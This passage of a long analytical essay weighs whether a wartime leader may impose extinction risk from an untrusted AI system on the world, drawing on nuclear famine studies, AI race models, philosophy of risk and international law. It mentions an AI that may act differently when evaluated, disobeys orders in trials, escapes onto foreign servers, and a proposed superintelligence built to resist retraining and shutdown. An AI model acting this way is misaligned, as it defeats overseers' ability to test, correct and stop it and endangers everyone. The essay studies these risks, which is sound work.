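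In 1942 Hitler controlled most of Europe and had a great deal to lose if the world burned. By March 1945 he had lost the war, and he ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories, bridges and power stations, which Speer worked to prevent. Speer is the main witness to both episodes and had reasons to present himself well, but the 1945 order is documented. It shows that Hitler, facing ruin, no longer cared what happened to the people who would outlive him.

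### Famine in countries at peace

The first nuclear test in 1945 could not have ignited the atmosphere, so that risk harmed no bystanders. A large nuclear war, however, would almost certainly harm people in countries that took no part in it, though researchers disagree about how badly. If enough soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it can block sunlight for years and ruin harvests worldwide.

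In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues published the most cited estimates of the resulting famine in the journal *Nature Food*. They fed different amounts of soot into a climate model, used the weather it produced to simulate crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people the remaining food could keep alive. The table gives four of their six cases. The first three represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the last represents a war between Russia and the United States and its allies.

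| Weapons exploded | Soot (million tonnes) | People killed directly | People without food at the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In every row, hunger kills many more people than the explosions do. India and Pakistan together have about 1.7 billion inhabitants, so even if all of them died, nearly 400 million of the deaths in the second row would be in other countries, most of them in places that no weapon had hit.

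The estimates depend heavily on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated a war with 100 weapons in 2018 and found that about 0.2 million tonnes would get there, too little to cause a famine. Researchers who had produced the higher estimates replied that the simulated fires had too little to burn, because the Los Alamos group had modelled a thinly built suburb instead of a dense city. A team at another American weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, later found that the result depended on how much fuel each square metre of a city contained. The historical evidence is mixed. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but Nagasaki, hit by a more powerful bomb, did not. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 rose well into the stratosphere as the sun heated it, which supports the idea that soot can rise this way.

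Xia and colleagues also assumed that international food trade would stop and that farmers would not switch to hardier crops. Trade and adaptation would save many people. But the estimates leave out radioactive fallout, damage to the ozone layer and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, all of which would kill more people.

In 2025, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed each step from weapons to fires, soot, climate and food, and found large uncertainties in all of them. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted to set up an independent panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, with a report due in 2027. Britain, France and Russia, all of which have nuclear weapons, voted against it. For now, the estimates of 255 million and 5.3 billion are best read as what would follow if the soot assumptions were right.

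### Why AI differs from both cases

The physicists of 1942 could calculate what it would take for the air to burn and check whether that could happen. The director of the president's laboratory has no comparable calculation and must rely on the results of her trials. GPT-6 Astra may also have behaved differently in its simulated exercises when it was being measured, which nitrogen does not do. The fact that the Trinity test did not set the air on fire is therefore no evidence that AI developers will be safe too.

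The famine is also limited, because soot falls out of the atmosphere within about a decade and more than a billion people survive even in the worst row of the table. Australia and New Zealand fare much better than most countries in the simulations, and any government can prepare by storing grain. Nothing comparable protects a country from an escaped AI system, since a copy can reach a server in New Zealand in seconds. An AI system could also cause a catastrophe without anyone choosing it, whereas nuclear war requires someone to decide to fire the weapons.

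### Siding with a superpower

The leader discussed so far rules a country of nine million, but a much larger state might take the same risk. A 2025 scenario model of superpower rivalry covers what would happen if the United States and China raced to superintelligence without any agreement. It assumes that AI will come to do most AI research, so the leading side's systems would improve fastest and its lead would keep growing.

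The model has three possible endings. One superpower might gain a decisive advantage over every other state. It might instead lose control of its AI systems, leading to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Or the side falling behind might realise that waiting would weaken its position and attack the leader's AI programme, starting a major war. The modellers expect this attack if the race is predictable or if each side can see the other's progress. Openness about AI projects would help outsiders learn of a danger, but it would also show the losing superpower when to strike.

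States outside the race have little hope of building superintelligence themselves, and the modellers think that none of them can force a superpower to stop. They can ally with one superpower and hope it wins, a strategy the modellers call the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of its systems and avoids a ruinous war. If these conditions were independent and each fairly likely, say 50, 80 and 80 per cent, the wager would succeed 32 per cent of the time. Even then, the ally would have no defence if its patron later decided to ignore its sovereignty.

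The wager does almost nothing to reduce the 20 per cent chance that the patron loses control. The ally would face that danger whichever side it joined, and may increase it by supplying chips, data centres or money that let its patron go faster. The wager gets the ally better treatment only if AI stays under human control.

The model depends on the assumption that a lead in AI keeps growing and decides everything else. The modellers accept that if progress levels off before AI can automate research, outcomes become much harder to predict. In that case they worry about mass manipulation, new weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, and a concentration of economic power that would deprive smaller countries of their diplomatic leverage.

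### Neutral in the market

The policy analyst Anton Leicht sees more room for other countries. In AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), he argues that neither Washington nor Beijing has decided what winning the AI race would mean. He focuses on middle powers, the advanced economies behind the two leaders, such as Japan, India, Canada and much of Europe.

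If the superpowers treat AI as a weapon, they will keep their best models for trusted partners, and a middle power will have to choose a patron and show that it can guard secrets. If they treat AI more like oil, they will want to sell it. A country with something to trade could then buy from both, much as India has stayed on workable terms with China while tying its economy closely to America's. Leicht considers this the most stable possibility. Middle powers would have the hardest time if the United States restricted the strongest models while China gave good ones away, because a country that chose the cheaper option might later need the stronger one. Low-income countries have the fewest options in all of these cases.

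Leicht treats neutrality as a question of access and prosperity. In his essay, he warns that middle powers depend on foreign chips and models, but he does not discuss an AI system that its owner cannot stop. A country could follow his advice, stay on good terms with both sides and become rich, and its citizens would still die if either side's system caused human extinction.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, has proposed a more aggressive plan for allies of the United States. While Leicht stresses that middle powers do not control the chips, models or services they need, Forethought stresses that the United States also depends on its allies, above all for advanced chips and the machines that make them, which come mostly from Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. It proposes that these allies demand access to the best American models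 in return, and be willing to supply China instead if they do not get it. Forethought admits that this threat is far outside what governments now consider.

Its boldest suggestion for a later stage is that allies should demand kill switches on American data centres. If the United States gained superintelligence and cut its allies off, they could destroy the computers it ran on. In principle the same switches could stop a system that its owners no longer controlled, making them one of the few measures that would give outsiders some protection against loss of control. They would work only if the system remained in those data centres and could not interfere with the switches. A superpower at war would also see them as a way for an enemy to disable its most valuable weapon.

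If the allies can't keep up, Forethought wants them to insist that superintelligence refuse to attack or dominate other countries. To be binding, the refusal would have to survive every American attempt to reverse it, including retraining the system, switching it off or sending the army to destroy the machines. Forethought acknowledges that this requires handing power to AI permanently, which might strike Americans as insane. It would also be a loss of control by definition, though a chosen one. If the system's goals were slightly wrong, the measure that protected the allies from American domination would also make the error impossible to fix.

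Forethought proposes that middle powers first ask for a pause, but expects the United States to refuse if the US government believes the risk of misalignment is low, because pausing would give up a lot for little benefit. Whether a pause happens would therefore depend on the risk estimate of the government that gains most from going ahead. Forethought also concedes that strengthening more countries could make the race worse, since competition can push states to hand power to misaligned AI.

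### What staying out can and cannot do

Neutrality protects a country when its neighbours have more to gain by leaving it alone. Switzerland survived the Second World War surrounded by Germany and its allies partly because its army could have blown up the Alpine tunnels that Germany wanted to use. Belgium was also neutral, but it lay on Germany's route to France, and Germany invaded it in 1914 and again in 1940. Both countries' fates depended on the calculations of a human government, which they could try to influence.

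If a superpower losing the AI race attacks its rival's data centres and chip factories, a country that hosts none of them is a less likely target. Its people might still go hungry, because a war between nuclear powers could put enough soot into the stratosphere to block sunlight and reduce harvests.

An escaped AI system would have no reason to respect neutrality. It would not be bound by treaties or deterred by reprisals, and if it sought computers and electricity, a neutral country's would be as useful to it as any other's. At the president's limit of a 35 per cent risk of extinction, a neutral country of ten million people would face 3.5 million expected deaths, compared with 3.15 million in his own country of nine million.

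A neutral government can still reduce its share of the danger by securing its own computers, so that an AI that escapes elsewhere has fewer places to run. This helps only a little unless other countries do the same. Sabotage, treaties, and offering a defeated leader a safe place to live could do more.

Outsiders could also lower the president's limit by supplying him with ordinary weapons. He tolerates so much risk because the AI system adds 35 percentage points to his chance of winning. Suppose foreign artillery and ammunition raised his chance without the system from 5 to 30 per cent, and his chance with it from 40 to 50 per cent. The system would then add only 20 points, and at k = 1 his limit would fall from 35 to 20 per cent.

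The law of neutrality restricts such help, which would also cut the opposing leader's chance of winning from 95 to 70 per cent. Previously, no AI system could have added more than five points, but one might then raise her chance to 80 per cent. If she also expected to be shot after a defeat and had a k of 1, she would accept a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe to use the system.

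## Whether such a risk may be imposed without consent

Nobody has asked the farmer on another continent whether she accepts the president's gamble. Häggström opens his paper on AI with a taxi driver who does ask his passenger. The taxi is carrying the passenger and two of his closest relatives towards a canal when the bridge starts to lift. The driver suggests jumping the gap to save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car, and the passenger refuses.

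The president's risk may be 35 times higher, it falls on eight billion people instead of four, and he does not plan to ask for their consent. He also has far more to gain than five minutes. Philosophers disagree about whether a large enough gain can make up for the lack of consent, and about whose gain counts.

### Asking everyone and asking nobody

A simple rule would forbid putting anyone at risk without their consent. Any resident could then stop everyone else from driving through town, and a neighbour could veto a coal fire because of the smoke. No airline could fly over people who had not accepted the small chance of a crash. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, calls the result "a society of stalemates", because everyone can block everyone else.

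The opposite rule requires no one's consent and allows any risk whose total benefits outweigh its expected harm, whoever benefits. Hansson says most risk analysis works this way, and he objects that it ignores who gains and who suffers. The rule would allow a factory that enriched a whole country even if all its fumes blew over one village. The president's gamble fails even this permissive rule, since it would kill far more people than it saved. But the rule doesn't protect the farmer as an individual, because a large enough benefit to other people could always outweigh her life.

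Doctors may not treat patients without their informed consent, and Häggström considers extending that principle to technology. He finds that it does not fit, because nobody could build anything that affects many people if each of them could refuse, and Hansson has argued that it should not be called informed consent if they can't. Häggström concludes that AI companies need the population's collective consent, given democratically. That would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and he sees neither at present.

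If the president held a referendum and all nine million of his citizens voted yes, they would still be only about 1 in 890 of the people at risk. A vote of the whole world would include the right people, but no institution could organise one in five weeks, and a majority would still impose the risk on everyone who voted no. People who lose a vote in a democracy can campaign to reverse it at the next election, but nobody could reverse a vote that led to extinction.

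### Rights against being put at risk

The farmer's right not to be killed might protect her better than a vote. If the president may not kill her, perhaps he may not risk killing her either. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Nozick asked how small the probability of harm must be before imposing the risk no longer violates someone's rights. A limit of one in a million, for example, would allow most driving, but Nozick did not think a theory of rights could supply a limit. People who believe in strict rights hold that stealing even a penny or a pin is theft. Since they think no harm is too small to count, it is hard for them to explain why some probabilities are too small to count. Hansson grants that a slight chance of a great harm is different from a slight harm, but he still concludes that a theory of rights has to take its limit from outside itself.

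This gap in the theory does little to help the president's case. Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year, an average risk of about 1 in 6,700 per person. A limit on permissible risk set just high enough to allow this would have to be more than 2,000 times higher to allow a 35 per cent risk. A right not to be killed would also mean very little if it allowed others to impose a one-in-three chance of death.

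The leader can wrong the farmer even if the gamble succeeds. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) discuss a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping friend. The gun does not fire and the friend never finds out, yet the man has plainly wronged him. A 35 per cent risk is close to having two bullets in a six-chamber revolver. Maheshwari and Nyholm also describe how the legal philosopher John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying a death trap in someone's path. The trap takes away a safe option even if she never steps on it.

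Compensation is another possible remedy. Nozick thought that people could forbid a dangerous activity before it hurt anyone, provided they compensated those whom the ban left badly off. His best-known example is people who want to enforce their rights by their own methods. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he thought the state could stop them because of the enormous risks they would create for others, but that it owed them something in return. By the same reasoning, the rest of the world could stop the president, and might then owe his people help against the enemy. The president could not make a similar offer to the farmer, because after an extinction she would be dead and nobody would be left to pay her.

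### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that an action is right if the person doing it could justify it to everyone else on grounds they could not reasonably reject. Supporters of this view, called contractualism, usually compare people one at a time, so they would not count a million people's headaches as worse than one person's loss of a leg.

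Contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's prospects before the event (ex ante) or their actual fates afterwards (ex post). Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante approach. In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full recovery and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Ex ante, the second vaccine is better for every child. Ex post, about a thousand children will have died, and their parents' objection to the second vaccine is stronger than anyone's objection to a limp.

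If contractualists look at what actually happens to people, they will find it hard to justify most public policy, because almost any road or power station will eventually kill somebody, as Aaron James observes in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). But if they look only at people's prospects, James finds it unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, adds that the ex ante approach gives moral weight to irrelevant facts about who the victims are. If doctors learned the names of the thousand children whom the second vaccine would fail, they would have to switch to the first, although the same number would die under the second vaccine whether or not their names were known. The approach can also lead to objectionable rules, such as one that forces a few people, chosen by lot, to undergo fatal medical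 experiments because the rule improves everyone's prospects. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* objects that the ex ante approach also cannot explain why society owes anything to the people who turn out to be unlucky.

The ex ante test, applied strictly, permits the president's gamble even when the risk is surprisingly high. If the gamble is forbidden, he loses the 35 percentage points that the AI system would add to his chance of survival. If it is allowed, the farmer loses as many points as the risk of extinction. When only these two people are compared, the gamble is acceptable at any risk below 35 per cent, which is the limit the president reached on his own with k = 1. Billions of other people have the same objection as the farmer, but their number makes no difference in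 a theory that never adds objections together.

Contractualists can avoid this result. Scanlon allowed numbers to decide between equally serious objections, and letting them decide between nearly equal ones would be a small step. Contractualists can also point out that a principle allowing the gamble would apply to everyone. A man with a fatal infection could break quarantine to reach a hospital whenever the danger to each person he passed was a little smaller than the danger he escaped. Everyone would then face risks from many desperate people, which gives everyone a good reason to reject the principle. Both answers rule out the president's gamble, but they do so by counting people or adding up risks. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, likewise concludes that the ex ante approach identifies something important but may not be a complete ethics of risk.

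### Living at someone else's mercy

Republican political theory, which dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, is concerned less with the size of a risk than with who controls it. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) describes the Roman idea that slaves were unfree even if their master let them do whatever they liked, because he could change his mind. Republicans say that one person dominates another if he can interfere with her choices whenever he wants, without her having any control over it and without having to answer for it.

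Maheshwari and Nyholm apply this idea to risk. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets and slashed the cars' tyres. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained that "they didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test". Maheshwari and Nyholm think that a company in this position wrongs the residents even if no car ever hits anyone, because their safety depends on its decisions and they have no say in them.

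On their account, a risk is dominating when one side has more power, the other cannot easily leave, and nothing makes the powerful side answer to the people it endangers. The president's gamble meets all three conditions. Someone who distrusts a swimming coach can find another one, but the farmer has nowhere to go. The president would also die in an extinction, but the farmer has no control over that penalty.

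Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply the same idea to AI systems, asking who decides about a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. In their example of a self-driving taxi, the passenger depends on the developer but has chosen to ride and can hold the developer to account. Other road users have made no such choice and can stop the taxis only by campaigning for a ban. Douglas and colleagues think the developer dominates the other road users but not the passenger. The president's soldiers and citizens are like passengers who benefit from the ride but did not choose the taxi. The farmer, who lives thousands of miles away, is like a pedestrian.

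Douglas and colleagues say that a developer can avoid dominating people by meeting its responsibilities to them, such as reducing the risk in advance and answering for it afterwards. This seems too generous. A kind slave owner may also take his responsibilities seriously, but republicans still say he dominates his slaves, because nobody can force him to meet those responsibilities. Enforcing a developer's duties from outside, as traffic law does with the taxis, would do more to protect the people at risk.

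A common objection to the theory is that it condemns too much. It seems to condemn even playing frisbee in a park, which exposes strangers to a small risk without their consent. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that imposing this risk is a reason against playing, but that other reasons usually outweigh it. The theory also has trouble with children, because Pettit's account of freedom concerns how adults should treat each other. About two billion of the people exposed to the president's gamble are under fifteen. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that risks to children can be wrong for other reasons, such as a failure of care. Pettit notes that the philosopher Niko Kolodny has challenged the importance republicans give to non-domination when they consider what the state owes its citizens.

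A more serious limitation is that domination depends on who has control, not on how large the danger is. If the president locked the AI system away, he would still dominate the farmer, because he could unlock it tomorrow. His careful neighbour, who has her own system, dominates the farmer too. But a world assembly answerable to everyone might dominate nobody even if it approved a 35 per cent risk of extinction, which would be a terrible decision. The theory implies that the president's gamble is wrong, but it needs a separate limit on how much risk even a legitimate authority may take.

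Republicans also predict that people in the farmer's position will try to please the person who has power over them, because they never know when he will change his mind. Maheshwari and Nyholm call this ingratiation. A small state that attaches itself to a superpower in the hope of kind treatment after the AI race is doing the same thing.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from the premise that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks when something else may override it. A benefit to someone else is not enough. But if each risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, she could forbid strangers to drive past her house, since their journeys do her no good. Traffic becomes acceptable when she may drive too, because she and the strangers accept the same risk from each other and all gain.

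People can also exchange different risks. A woman might live near a factory that makes paint she never uses, and take medicine from a distant factory whose neighbours buy the paint. Each side bears a small risk for the other's benefit. But a society could also give its upper class a safe and comfortable life while its workers did the dangerous jobs and were only slightly better off than they would be alone. Hansson therefore adds a fairness requirement, and his final rule allows a risk only if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed to it.

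The president's gamble is not part of such a system. Its defenders could propose one in which every nation agrees that any country facing massacre may use an AI system like his. The farmer would then be exposed to other countries' gambles in return for a chance of rescue for her own. If the threatened country has nine million people and she is as likely as anyone to live there, her chance of living there is about 1 in 890. The AI system would raise her chance of survival by 35 percentage points if she did, so the agreement adds about 1 in 2,500 to her overall chance of survival. She should reject any gamble with a higher risk of extinction than that. In practice, she lives in New Zealand and is less likely to need rescue than someone in a small country with a hostile neighbour, so the acceptable risk for her would be lower still.

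Hansson calls his rule preliminary. He does not define a fair share of the advantages or specify what the exposed person's life should be compared with. If the comparison is with her life without the system, and she would be very poor without it, almost any system works to her advantage. Maheshwari and Nyholm would also require that the system not involve domination, which would exclude a bargain that one side can change at will.

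Under Hansson's rule, the president also has to justify the risk to the farmer, and this affects how much evidence he needs. Hansson gives the example of a man who checks a revolver and may then say he knows it is unloaded. If someone points it at his head and asks whether to pull the trigger, he can still sensibly say no. The higher the stakes, the more certainty he is entitled to demand. The director's trials might give her enough evidence to let the system schedule supply trucks, but no grounds for telling the farmer that it can safely command an army.

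### What the public has agreed to

There is no world vote to consult, so opinion polls are the nearest substitute. Häggström says they suggest that a silent majority, at least in the West, supports slowing the race towards superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

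The condition of public support is close to Häggström's idea of collective consent, and the institute published a survey showing that the public had not consented. Of 2,000 American adults, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. In a YouGov survey of British adults that Time magazine reported in February 2025, 60 per cent supported outlawing AI that is smarter than humans, and 87 per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

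Campaign groups commissioned both polls, and answers on an unfamiliar subject can depend on how the question is worded. The 64 per cent figure also combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban. The United States and Britain together have only about 5 per cent of the world's population, and the respondents were not at war. People in a city under bombardment might well want to use whatever the laboratory has, but bystanders would have no such reason to change their minds. If most bystanders reject a risk that comes with a promise of cures and higher incomes, they would probably reject one taken for the sake of somebody else's war.

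Hundreds of millions of people use AI chatbots, but that doesn't show that they accept the dangers of AI. They agreed to use a product, much as the taxi passenger agreed to a ride, not to let a foreign government hand its army to a system that had disobeyed in trials. Polls can show that consent is missing, but majority support would not supply it. Even if 64 per cent of the world supported the president, nearly three billion people would still not have agreed.

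### Duties to one's own people

The president's best defence is that he owes more to his own people than to strangers. Most people accept a similar idea in private life. Hansson writes that he has stronger duties to his own children than to his neighbour's, and stronger duties to his neighbour's children than to complete strangers. He adds that he still has some duty to strangers. A head of government has also taken on the job of protecting a particular population, which relies on him to do it.

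The kind of benefit matters too. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, compares two drivers who put pedestrians at slightly greater risk by speeding. One is taking an injured man to hospital to save him from chronic pain, and the other only wants to give somebody more pleasure. Knutsson finds the first acceptable and the second unjustifiable, because risking great harm is much harder to defend when doing so prevents nothing bad. A president trying to prevent a massacre is more like the first driver, but the comparison helps him only if the risk he adds is also small.

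The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that special ties can increase what a person owes to those close to him but can't reduce what he owes to everyone else. A father may spend his savings on medicine for his own daughter and nothing on other sick children, but he may not steal the medicine from another child. The president's special duties could justify spending the treasury on his own people's defence, or refusing to send aid abroad during the war, but exposing foreigners to a risk of death is more like stealing the medicine.

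Someone who rejects Pogge's limit can still ask how much partiality the gamble requires. Suppose the enemy would kill all nine million citizens if it won, and the AI system would save 3.15 million of them on average. At a 1 per cent risk of extinction, the expected deaths abroad would be about 80 million, so the president would have to value one compatriot as much as 25 foreigners. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, he would have to value one compatriot as much as two or three foreigners, which many people would find reasonable in a leader.

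### Supreme emergency

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer developed the best-known argument that a community in mortal danger may override the rights of outsiders. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he calls such a danger a supreme emergency. He took the phrase from Winston Churchill, who used it in December 1939 to argue for mining the waters of neutral Norway to stop iron ore from reaching Germany. Churchill said that small nations must not tie Britain's hands while it was fighting for their freedom. Walzer thought that Churchill was exaggerating Britain's danger at the time.

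Walzer normally forbids any deliberate attack on innocent people, even to win a just war. A supreme emergency lifts the ban only if the danger is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. Walzer thought Nazi rule over Europe met the second condition because it threatened everything decent in human life. He thought Britain might have been justified in bombing German cities while it stood alone and had no other way of striking back. By 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and the emergency was over, but most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after that.

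Walzer was less sure about a threat to one nation alone. He was inclined to let its leaders override the rights of innocent people if their own people would otherwise be enslaved or exterminated, though he said he reached this view with hesitation. He did not extend this permission to individuals, who may fight their attackers but may not kill bystanders to save themselves.

This rules out any appeal to the president's own fate. Prison or a firing squad would be a personal disaster, and his removal from office may even be good for the country. An occupation in which one in twenty citizens die is much worse, but Walzer probably would not have put it in the same class as extermination. If the enemy plans to kill the whole population and its army is five weeks from the capital, both of Walzer's conditions hold. The president then has a serious case, but any citizen could make the same case,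 and it would be just as strong if he were safely abroad.

Many philosophers reject the exemption. Elizabeth Anscombe, who opposed Oxford's 1956 honorary degree for Harry Truman because of the atomic bombings, held that nothing can justify choosing to kill the innocent. C. A. J. Coady argued that if a government may kill innocent people to save its community, a stateless group facing destruction could claim the same right, and so could terrorists who believed they were in that position. He preferred to drop the exemption altogether. Igor Primoratz kept a narrower version, limited to preventing the extermination of a people or its expulsion from its land, but not the mere loss of political independence.

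Deciding when the conditions hold is a further problem, because the leader who declares the emergency is also the person with the most to gain from it, and he does so when he is frightened and short of time. A president facing a firing squad will find it easy to believe that his country's future depends on his survival.

### Risking every people to save one

The president needs Walzer's exemption even though it covers governments that attack innocent people on purpose, and he hopes that no bystander will be harmed. Just war theory allows soldiers to cause some unintended harm to civilians, as when they bomb a munitions factory near a village, but only if the expected harm is in proportion to what the attack achieves. The 2.8 billion expected deaths are out of proportion to any country's survival, so the exemption would have to cover far more than Walzer used it for.

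Walzer did apply it to one policy that endangered almost everyone. In the same book he argued that nuclear war could never be justified, but that threatening it might be, for the time being, because neither side had any other protection against the other's weapons. The threat exposed neutral countries to a risk of fallout and famine without their consent. If this was permissible, the president might ask why he may not endanger bystanders to prevent a massacre.

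A government that threatens nuclear retaliation hopes to make nuclear war less likely, and if the threat works, bystanders are safer too. But the president's use of his AI system would expose bystanders to a danger that might not otherwise exist, without protecting them from anything. Walzer also thought that governments relying on nuclear threats had a duty to look for an alternative, which assumes they would survive long enough to find one.

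Walzer's later essay "Emergency Ethics" (1988) makes it even harder to extend the argument to a global catastrophe, because it bases the exemption on the value of a community that continues from one generation to the next. Extinction would end about two hundred countries and thousands of peoples, so a leader who risked it would endanger the very thing that justifies his exemption. If his population faces total massacre, he can at least say that the gamble does not make his own people worse off, since it raises their chance of survival from 5 to 40 per cent even if every failure kills them all. If defeat would kill one in twenty, he can say this only up to the 1.8 per cent risk worked out earlier.

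The strongest reply on the president's behalf is that forbidding the gamble would be unfair to the people he leads. Hansson describes a chemical factory with a serious gas leak. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Releasing the gas means ten expected deaths instead of 0.9. Hansson still thinks a rational manager might refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to place nearly all the danger on one person. A nation facing massacre is in the repairman's position. If everyone else insists that the president do nothing, nine million people face near-certain death so that the others can avoid a smaller risk.

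They may also have asked for help and been refused. In April 1994, two weeks after the genocide in Rwanda began, the UN Security Council voted to cut its peacekeeping force there from about 2,500 to 270. It is hard to see why people whom the rest of the world has abandoned should accept their own deaths to spare it a slight danger.

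## What international law forbids, excuses and leaves open

A people abandoned by the rest of the world may have a strong moral complaint, but their government still owes legal duties to other countries. Some of these come from treaties, which bind the states that join them. Others come from custom, meaning practices that states follow because they accept them as law, and custom binds nearly every state. Governments have written no treaty about gambling with an untrusted AI system, so lawyers must work from rules that states developed for air pollution, rivers, weapons and war.

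### Duties before the crisis

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in western Canada, damaged farms across the American border. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that a state may not let activities on its territory cause serious injury by fumes in another state. The damage had already happened, so the tribunal did not have to decide how much a state must do about damage that may never happen.

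A UN body of legal experts took up that question in 1978. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, describes the long disagreements that followed, the last of which he managed himself. Robert Quentin-Baxter, who first led the work, found no simple formula for reconciling one state's freedom to act with another's freedom from harm. But he concluded from state practice that a state where a danger arises owes other states "a duty to contain that danger".

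Under Article 3 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm in other countries, or at least to minimise the risk. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state that takes all reasonable measures has met it even if harm occurs. The articles apply when significant harm is very likely, and also when disastrous harm is unlikely but possible, so a state can't ignore a risk of extinction just because it is small. A state must take more care when the activity is more dangerous.

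Before permitting a dangerous activity, a state must assess the risk, warn the countries that may be affected and wait up to six months for their replies. The president cannot wait six months, but his government could have given the warning while it was building the system. He could withhold information that is vital to national security, though he would still have to cooperate in good faith with the countries at risk. Those countries cannot veto the activity. The articles require states to weigh its benefits against the danger, and Pemmaraju says an earlier draft was meant to allow activities that do society more good than harm.

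The articles may not cover AI at all. The Commission limited them to harm that follows from the physical nature of an activity. For example, they cover the risk that a weapons stockpile will explode by accident, but not the risk that someone will later fire the weapons in a war. Drones that keep flying after the president orders them to stop are a physical danger much like the accidental explosion. A program that copies itself onto foreign computers fits less well, and no international court has ruled on such a case.

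The UN General Assembly only "took note" of the articles, in Pemmaraju's words, and states have not turned them into a treaty. The basic duty still binds states because it is customary law. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, recognised it in 1996 and relied on it again in its unanimous July 2025 opinion on climate change. The Court advised that states must use all the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that the seriousness of the threat makes the required standard of care strict. It also said that the size of a risk depends on both how likely and how severe the harm is.

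This advisory opinion is not binding, although governments and other courts treat such opinions as strong evidence of what customary international law requires. It concerns the environment, so applying it to AI is an argument by analogy. The analogy is fairly good on severity, since extinction is worse than anything the Court was considering, but it is weaker on the science, because scientists know far more about how emissions warm the planet than about how an AI system might escape.

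If a state had a duty to prevent human extinction, it would breach that duty when nobody was left to complain. The Commission's rules on when a state is responsible for breaking the law appear in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Under Article 14, a state that must prevent an event breaches its duty when the event happens. Pemmaraju reports that Julio Barbosa, who took over from Quentin-Baxter, likewise wanted to let an affected state seek redress only after harm had occurred.

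A state can break its separate duties to assess and warn even if no harm follows. In 2015 the Court found that Costa Rica had broken the law by building a road along a river on its border with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental risk, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. By the same reasoning, the president's state could break the law by switching the system on without an assessment, even if the system then obeyed every order.

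### Precaution and the right to life

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The argument has three premises. Researchers disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but they generally accept that the probability is not zero. Under the precautionary principle, governments should not put off preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty when delay could have irreversible results. Human rights law requires states to protect life as well as to refrain from taking it. The paper concludes that states must regulate AI now, without waiting for scientists to agree on the danger.

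Druzin and colleagues see this as filling a gap, because neither the European Union's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI deals directly with extinction. The act requires that people be able to stop certain high-risk systems safely, and the convention commits its members to keep AI consistent with human rights. Neither would restrain the president in any case, because the act excludes military uses and the convention excludes national defence.

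Druzin and colleagues' argument depends on treating precaution as a general principle of international law that covers any threat to human existence. States wrote its best-known version, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, to protect the environment. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges noted that some lawyers regarded it as custom in environmental law, but said it was "less than clear" that states accepted it more widely. In 2010 the International Court of Justice considered a precautionary approach in a dispute over pulp mills on a river, but refused to require the state building them to prove they were safe. Precaution is now well established in environmental law, though lawyers still argue about how much it requires. Outside that field, Druzin and colleagues are mostly arguing for what the law should become.

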